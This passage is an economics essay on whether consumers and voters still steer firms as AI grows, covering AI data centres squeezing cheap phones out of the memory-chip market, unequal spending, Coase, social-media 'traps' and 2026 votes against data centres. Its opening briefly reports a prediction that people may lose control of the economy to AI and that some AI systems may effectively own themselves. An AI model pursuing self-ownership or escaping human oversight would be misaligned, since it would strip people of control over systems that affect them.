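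Kulveit and colleagues expect people to struggle to keep control. AI labour may be too fast, extensive and complex for them to oversee, and some AI systems may in effect own themselves. They also doubt that people can rely on governments, arguing that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent citizens whose work it no longer needs. These are predictions, and a democracy might well keep representing people who pay little tax, as democracies already do for pensioners. But the worry applies directly to transfers, because people who depend on them can keep their buying power only as long as the state keeps paying.

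Ownership and transfers could preserve people's influence as customers, but only by making it depend on other kinds of power. Someone who lives on dividends from automated firms can influence the bakery as a customer as long as her ownership rights hold. Someone who lives on a state payment needs enough political influence to protect it.

### Cheap phones and data centres

People are already competing with AI for memory chips. IDC (2025), a market research firm, said last December that the main manufacturers had moved production from the memory used in phones and computers to the kinds that AI data centres need, which earn them more. A year later, supply agreements and orders for AI took about half of the available capacity, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026).

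Cheap phones have been affected most. IDC expects manufacturers to ship around 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025. Its previous forecast for 2027 was 285 million, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). These phones' share of the market would fall from about 42 percent to 19 percent. Some of the decline comes from phones rising above $200, but IDC also expects total shipments to fall by about a quarter, from 1.27 billion to 953 million.

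*Thanks, AI companies* (Rao, 2026) cites figures from the research firm Omdia showing that memory made up 59 percent of the cost of components in phones under $400 in early 2026. Suppose a $150 phone contains $40 of memory and a $1,000 phone contains $80. If the price of memory doubles and the makers pass on the full cost, the price of the cheap phone rises by 27 percent and that of the expensive one by 8 percent. Gangwar reports that IDC expects shipments of iPhones to fall by 2.8 percent in 2027 and shipments of Android phones, which include most of the cheap ones, to fall by 15.8 percent.

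IDC expects phone buyers to spend more money on fewer phones in 2027. Total revenue from phones would rise by 1.9 percent, to $650 billion, because the average price would reach $682. New memory capacity would eventually ease the shortage, but Gangwar reports that AI and servers are likely to get it first, and that IDC expects no relief until the second half of 2028.

This looks like the competition for resources that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but most of it doesn't yet involve machines buying for themselves. Much of the demand for data centres still comes from people, including ChatGPT users and the 250 million customers who, according to an Amazon report that Affonso cites, have used Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus. Data centres also serve businesses that sell to people, and some are being built for future customers who may never come. For the most part, then, people who want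 AI are outbidding people with less money who want cheap phones.

Someone shopping for a $150 phone can't tell from the price whether the data centres causing the shortage ultimately serve people or only other automated firms, because the shortage would be the same either way. Telling the two cases apart would require records of what the data centres are computing and who ultimately pays for it.

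## People with little money and people who are not customers

Someone who can no longer find a $150 phone still wants one, but other buyers have outbid her. If every penny spent is a vote, as Mises held, some households cast far more votes than others, and some of the people a firm affects cast none.

### How unequal the votes are

Economists' estimates of how much US consumer spending comes from the richest tenth of earners vary widely. Hoham and Yang, in *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility*, give figures of roughly 20 percent, from the government's survey of household spending, and 49 percent, from the research firm Moody's Analytics. Horwich (2026), in *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?*, puts the survey's figure at 23 percent for 2024 and Moody's at just over 45 percent.

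In the survey, households report what they spent out of their own pockets. It leaves out what others pay for them, such as health insurance from an employer. The survey's total is now less than 60 percent of consumer spending in the national accounts. It also covers rich households poorly. The top fifth receive about 47 percent of all income in this survey, but 60 percent in a Federal Reserve survey that reaches more rich households.

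Moody's infers each income group's spending by subtracting its estimated savings, which are based on data on wealth and financial flows, from its income. If a household with $100 of income saved $20 but Moody's estimates that it saved $10, its spending appears to be $90 instead of $80. Beacon Economics, a consultancy, doubts the results because the top fifth receive about half of US income after taxes and benefits, and richer people save a larger share of their income, so the top fifth should account for less than half of spending. Moody's latest figure for them is 60 percent, according to *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy* (Pringle, 2026).

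The top tenth's true share of spending probably lies between the two estimates, since the survey misses rich households and Moody's figure is hard to reconcile with income data. Even the lowest estimate implies very unequal votes. If the top tenth of earners do 20 percent of the spending, they spend on average 2.25 times as much per person as everyone else. At 49 percent, they spend more than eight times as much.

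How much this matters depends on the product. Nobody eats eight times as much bread as her neighbours, so votes for bread are closer to equal than votes for land, electricity or memory chips. But money can still change what a bakery makes. Suppose the automated bakery has room for one more batch each morning. A hundred poorer families would each buy a basic loaf for $1.50, and twenty richer households would each buy a raspberry tart for $9. Ingredients cost 60 cents for a loaf and $2 for a tart. The loaves would add $90 to profit and the tarts $140, so the bakery makes tarts. If the poorer families had more money and could pay $2.50 a loaf, the loaves would add $190 and the bakery would make those instead, although nobody's taste had changed.

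### Mises on where fortunes come from

Mises accepted that the rich cast more votes in the market, but replied in *Human Action* that this inequality results from consumers' earlier votes. In a pure market economy, he argued, people become rich by supplying what consumers want and stay rich only if they keep using their wealth in ways that consumers will pay for.

This is a fair account of some fortunes. A woman who gets rich by selling better bread at a lower price has done what her customers wanted, and they knew they were paying her. The account is less convincing for her heirs. Suppose her grandson inherits $2 million and leaves it in a fund that owns shares in hundreds of companies. If the fund earns 4 percent a year after inflation, he can spend $80,000 a year indefinitely. Mises could point out that the companies still have to please buyers to earn that return, but the grandson doesn't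 have to please anyone or even choose the companies.

His grandmother's customers were choosing bread. If purchases give buyers influence only over what they were choosing between, those customers did not decide that her grandson should have a larger say over what bakeries make today. His votes are her gift rather than the choice of consumers, even if, as a defender could add, leaving him the money was one of her wants. That may be a good defence of inheritance, though even Hutt wanted to tax it heavily.

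Monopoly is a harder case for Mises. When the town's only bakery raised its price to $4.40 and baked 50 fewer loaves a week, its profit rose by $210. Over a year, the owner gains almost $11,000 in extra votes by supplying less bread. Mises treated monopoly prices as an exception to consumers' rule, so he would have to treat fortunes made from them as an exception too.

His reply also assumes that people with few votes can earn more by serving others, which would be much harder if AI did most paid work. Owning firms would then matter more. Pringle reports that the top fifth of earners in the United States already hold almost 90 percent of company shares and mutual funds.

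### Costs to people outside the sale

A poor shopper has a little influence over the bakery, but a neighbour who buys nothing has none through the market. An externality is a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on someone who is not party to it. Suppose a late-night delivery is worth $6 more to the customer than the price and earns the bakery $4 in profit, so together they gain $10. The van wakes a neighbour, who would need $15 to make up for the lost sleep. The delivery leaves the three of them $5 worse off in total, but it goes ahead because neither the customer nor the bakery bears the $15.

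Better software won't solve this problem if it only makes the bakery more responsive to customers. If more of them want late deliveries, the van will wake the neighbour more often.

The British economist Ronald Coase replied in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960) that the people involved can bargain. The neighbour could offer $12 to have the delivery cancelled, split so that the bakery and its customer are both better off. Together they would gain $2, and she would gain $3. If the law instead gave her a right to quiet, the bakery would have to offer her at least $15 for permission. That is more than the delivery is worth, so the bakery would cancel it in this case too.

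Now suppose the noise costs her only $6. If the bakery has the right to deliver, she won't pay the $10 needed to stop it. If she has the right to quiet, the bakery can buy her permission for $8. The delivery goes ahead in both cases. So when bargaining is free, the law determines who pays whom but not whether the bakery delivers.

One of Coase's examples was a dispute in Victorian London between a confectioner with noisy machinery and the doctor next door. The court ruled for the doctor. Coase observed that the two could still have struck a deal afterwards, and that protecting the doctor from noise meant harming the confectioner. If such bargains were always possible, consumer sovereignty would extend to the neighbour, because he could buy quiet from the confectioner.

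Coase knew that real bargaining is costly, and it often fails. The neighbour may need $15 to accept the noise but have only $8 to spend on stopping it. The van then goes out if the law gives the bakery the right and stays in if the law gives it to her. Her small budget limits what she can get by bargaining, just as it limits what she can buy.

A deal is harder to reach when many households are involved. If the $15 falls on 150 households at 10 cents each, none will spend an evening negotiating, and each would do best if the others paid. If every household had a right to quiet, any one could refuse permission until it got most of the $10. AI agents could do the negotiating for almost nothing, but people would still have a reason to let others pay or to hold out for more.

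Bargaining also requires that people know who owns what. The bakery has reserved most of the spare capacity on the local power line. If it isn't clear whether the bakery or the town has the better claim to it, neither will want to pay the other. People who don't exist yet can't bargain at all. If the bakery drains an underground water supply that takes centuries to refill, the people who will need it in 2150 can't make an offer. A government could act for them, but then people alive today would be deciding what future people want.

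The shoe repairer has a different kind of complaint, because he lost the corner on the main street when the bakery offered more rent. Economists usually treat losses that come through prices separately, because what a tenant loses from a higher rent, the landlord gains. There may therefore be no waste that a bargain could remove. But even if the outcome is efficient, the repairer's case matters to the question of influence, because he has to live with a decision in which his wants counted only as far as his money went.

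### Giving a say to everyone affected

Many political philosophers would start from the all-affected principle, which holds that if a collective decision affects you, you should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini describes it as one of three main answers to the democratic boundary problem, the question of who should have a say in a decision for it to count as democratic. Its closest rival gives a say to the people subjected to the decision, and a less popular answer gives it to people who share national, social or cultural ties.

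A bakery doesn't make laws for anyone, so the all-affected principle is the most natural of these to apply to it. The miller would have a say in the payment terms, and the woken neighbour in the deliveries. But it is hard to decide who else should have a say. Angell and Huseby (2020) point out in *The All Affected Principle* that anyone who holds the principle has to decide which interests count, and whether a decision must actually, probably or only possibly affect them. A woman who might have opened a cake shop on the corner is possibly affected by the bakery's lease, and so is a wheat farmer on another continent.

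In 2007 the political philosopher Robert Goodin showed in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* that the principle can also be circular. We can't tell whom a decision affects until somebody has made it, and what they decide depends on who takes part. If the bakery's customers decide who gets the corner, they may choose the bakery, and the shoe repairer loses, whereas the repairer's customers may choose the repairer, and then the bakery's customers have to walk further. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision could affect, which gives nearly everybody a say in nearly everything.

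*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's reading of the principle as the only coherent one and concludes that the principle then can't be used to draw boundaries, which was its original purpose. It adds that the principle doesn't obviously imply equal votes. If people deserve a say because they have something at stake, those with more at stake might deserve a larger one.

On Goodin's reading, every firm's coverage would be close to zero, but so would every government's. For a firm, it is more useful to take one decision at a time and count only the people it substantially affects. If the van wakes 19 households to serve one, coverage on that decision is 5 percent, even if almost everyone in town buys the bakery's bread.

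This still leaves out people who are not yet born. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that this is not a problem, because we can't affect people who will live several generations from now. A familiar argument for this kind of view is that our choices change who will be born, so they don't make any particular person worse off than she would otherwise have been. But if we use up a water supply, the people alive in 2150 will still have to live without it, whoever they are.

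### Users who don't pay

Users of a free service are unusual because they deal with the firm every day but somebody else pays it. If spending steers firms, a service funded by advertising should do what its advertisers want. Users still have some influence, since advertisers pay only because people see the advertisements. But to the company, each user is worth what advertisers will pay for her attention, which may be much less than the service is worth to her.

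In 2022 the typical Facebook user would have wanted about ten times what the company earned from an average user in a month to give up the service for that month. Suppose a change to the service would be worth $2 a month to every user but would shorten their visits, reducing advertising revenue by 10 cents per user each month. A company that charged its users could make the change, raise its monthly price by a dollar and leave everyone better off. A company that depends on advertisers would lose 10 cents per user and gain nothing. It could offer a paid version, but users who couldn't afford it would still matter to the company only as an audience for advertisers.

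### Users who would rather nobody had the product

The number of people who use a service may not even show whether they want it to exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested this with US college students in summer 2023, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. The main samples included 371 active TikTok users and 235 active Instagram users.

The researchers asked each user how much she would need to be paid to switch off her account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs on. They then asked how much she would need if all the participating students at her university were also asked to switch off in return for payment. Finally, she chose between switching off all of those students' accounts, including her own, and leaving them all on. She made further choices that showed how much she would pay, or need to be paid, to have them all switched off. As in the market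 for computer games, a random offer removed any reason to misstate these amounts.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment they needed if others were asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would *pay* to have everyone leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay to have everyone leave | 60% | 46% |

Students who didn't use TikTok would have paid even more to have the others leave, $65 on average.

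These answers fit together once we separate two ways of being without TikTok. A student can be without it because nobody has it, or because she alone has left. If we set the value of a world where nobody has it at zero, then

payment needed to leave alone = value of using it − value of being without it while others use it

The average TikTok user is $24 worse off than if nobody had TikTok, but if she alone left, she would be $79 worse off than in that world. Staying is therefore $55 better for her than leaving alone, so she stays. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. When they asked users who preferred a world without the platform why they still used it, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

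Economists usually infer that a person who uses a product benefits from its existence. That inference fails in a trap, even if she is perfectly rational. Her use shows only that she prefers having the product to being left out, and it makes being left out a little worse for everybody else. Escaping a trap, like organising a boycott, requires many people to act together. But boycotters give up something they like, whereas many of these students would have been glad to give up the product.

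A firm can attract users, and so profit, either by improving its product or by making life worse for people without it. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's iPhones, which show messages from Android phones in green bubbles, so iPhone users can see who doesn't own one. Software that only maximised profit would not favour improving the product over making life worse for non-users.

The experiment doesn't show that most users want to abolish these platforms. The mass switch-off required two thirds of the students at a university to take part, and the researchers never recruited that many, so it never happened. Only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to join the study, and those who refused probably liked the platforms more. When the researchers asked Instagram users directly, 57 percent of those who had agreed to join said they would prefer a world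 without the platform, compared with 39 percent of those who had refused. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47 percent.

Only 33 percent of TikTok users in the main sample said they would prefer a world without it, while 60 percent would have paid for everyone at their university to leave it for a month. The difference may be because a month's break at one university is less drastic than abolition. Instagram users would on average have paid $6 for everyone to leave, but this reflects the strong feelings of a minority, since the median user would have needed to be paid $10 to accept it.

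When the researchers put the same questions to 272 students who used map apps such as Google Maps, the average student needed a large payment to have everyone give up the apps. The earlier results therefore don't seem to come from a dislike of technology or from the way the researchers asked. So at least a substantial minority of users appear to be keeping a product going that they would rather nobody had.

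### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November 2026, voters in dozens of American communities had some power to limit data centres for everyone, which the students didn't have over TikTok. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states. Giella's *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped them.

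The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Granville and Urbana banned data centres outright, while Sunbury banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. Some Illinois questions were only advisory. Monterey Park, California, had passed a permanent ban earlier in the year with 88 percent of the vote, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

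Opponents of data centres worried about utility bills and pollution, and many wanted a say in whether the centres were built in their towns. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that citizens, not officials, started more than half of the measures, and that 77 percent of voters voted against data centres.

As buyers, these people could have done almost nothing. A household can't choose a power grid without the data centre on it, and the businesses that rent computing there may have no customers in town. A resident who stopped using chatbots would barely affect demand for the data centre. Some of those who voted against data centres presumably use chatbots and intend to keep using them, just as the bakery's customers might like getting late deliveries but hate being woken by other people's.

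The votes also bear on Lindblom's worry that business shapes the opinions of the voters who are supposed to control it. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, the political fund that Greg Brockman helped to finance, spent millions on races across the country, and that an affiliate spent heavily in Ohio, both with little success. This is an imperfect test, because the fund was backing candidates as well as data centres. Still, voters could compare the advertisements' claims with their own electricity bills, the kind of check on persuasion that Hayek had in mind.

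### What the voters couldn't reach

Voting also leaves out some of the people a decision affects. Only residents of Trenton, Ohio, could vote on the city's data-centre ban. Households just outside the city limits had no vote, though they may draw on the same grid. Neither did people in the next town, who would be affected if the developer moved there, or people elsewhere who would have used the computing. Within a city, a majority could keep data centres out of its own neighbourhoods and accept them in other people's. Mahoney writes that data centres are already more likely to end up in communities of colour.

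Restrictions may also come too late to stop a project. About 80 percent of Trenton's voters backed a ban on data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, but the property company Prologis was already building one there that would use 250. On 12 November, Prologis sued the city, arguing that Trenton had approved the project in 2025 and that the company had since spent more than $42 million on it. *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions* (Knobel, 2026) reports that work on the site continued. Also on 12 November, planners in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, voted 5–0 to approve a data centre because the developers had applied before the city tightened its rules. Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process* describes similar lawsuits across the country.

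The problem Coase identified with unclear rights applies to Trenton. If Prologis has a right to build, residents who want to stop it would have to pay it not to. If it doesn't, Prologis would have to get their permission. Until a court decides, neither side knows who should make the offer.

### Who gets the credit for a law

Defenders of consumer sovereignty have a good answer to much of this, because few of them claim that purchases can solve every problem. Mises blamed pollution and similar harms largely on gaps in the law of property and liability. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted that factory smoke and noise require some form of regulation because prices can't deal with them. On this view, the law limits what a firm may do to outsiders, and buyers direct the firm within those limits.

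Taxing harm to people who aren't customers can work well with an automated firm. If a bakery has to pay a tax of $15 for each late-night delivery, it will stop making deliveries that are worth only $10. Its software doesn't need to be programmed to protect anyone's sleep, because the tax adds the harm from lost sleep to the bakery's costs.

But this answer means that mainly voters, not the bakery's customers, decide whether the neighbour sleeps. If people in town came to mind the noise less, they could vote to lower the tax and the van would go out again, whereas it wouldn't if customers wanted late deliveries a little more. The credit for that part of the bakery's conduct therefore belongs to the voters.

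Customers and voters are often largely the same people, as a defender can say, but they have different amounts of influence in each role. A household in the top tenth has two to eight times as many votes in the market as other households, but no more at the polls. The two groups also differ in membership, since customers abroad can't vote on what a firm may do, while voters who buy nothing from it can.

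Two days after the 2026 midterm elections, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds and asked lawmakers for clear rules, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). It had reason to expect new rules, because 32 of the 34 winning candidates for governor in races that the Associated Press had called supported tighter regulation of data centres, and 12 supported bans or pauses. An industry group replied that towns which keep data centres out will lose tax revenue. That loss is real, but the voters who impose a ban will also bear it.

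Voters also don't need to be a firm's direct or indirect customers. Trenton's 25-megawatt limit applies to a data centre whether it serves ChatGPT users or only other automated firms, and residents could vote for the limit without knowing which kind they were getting.
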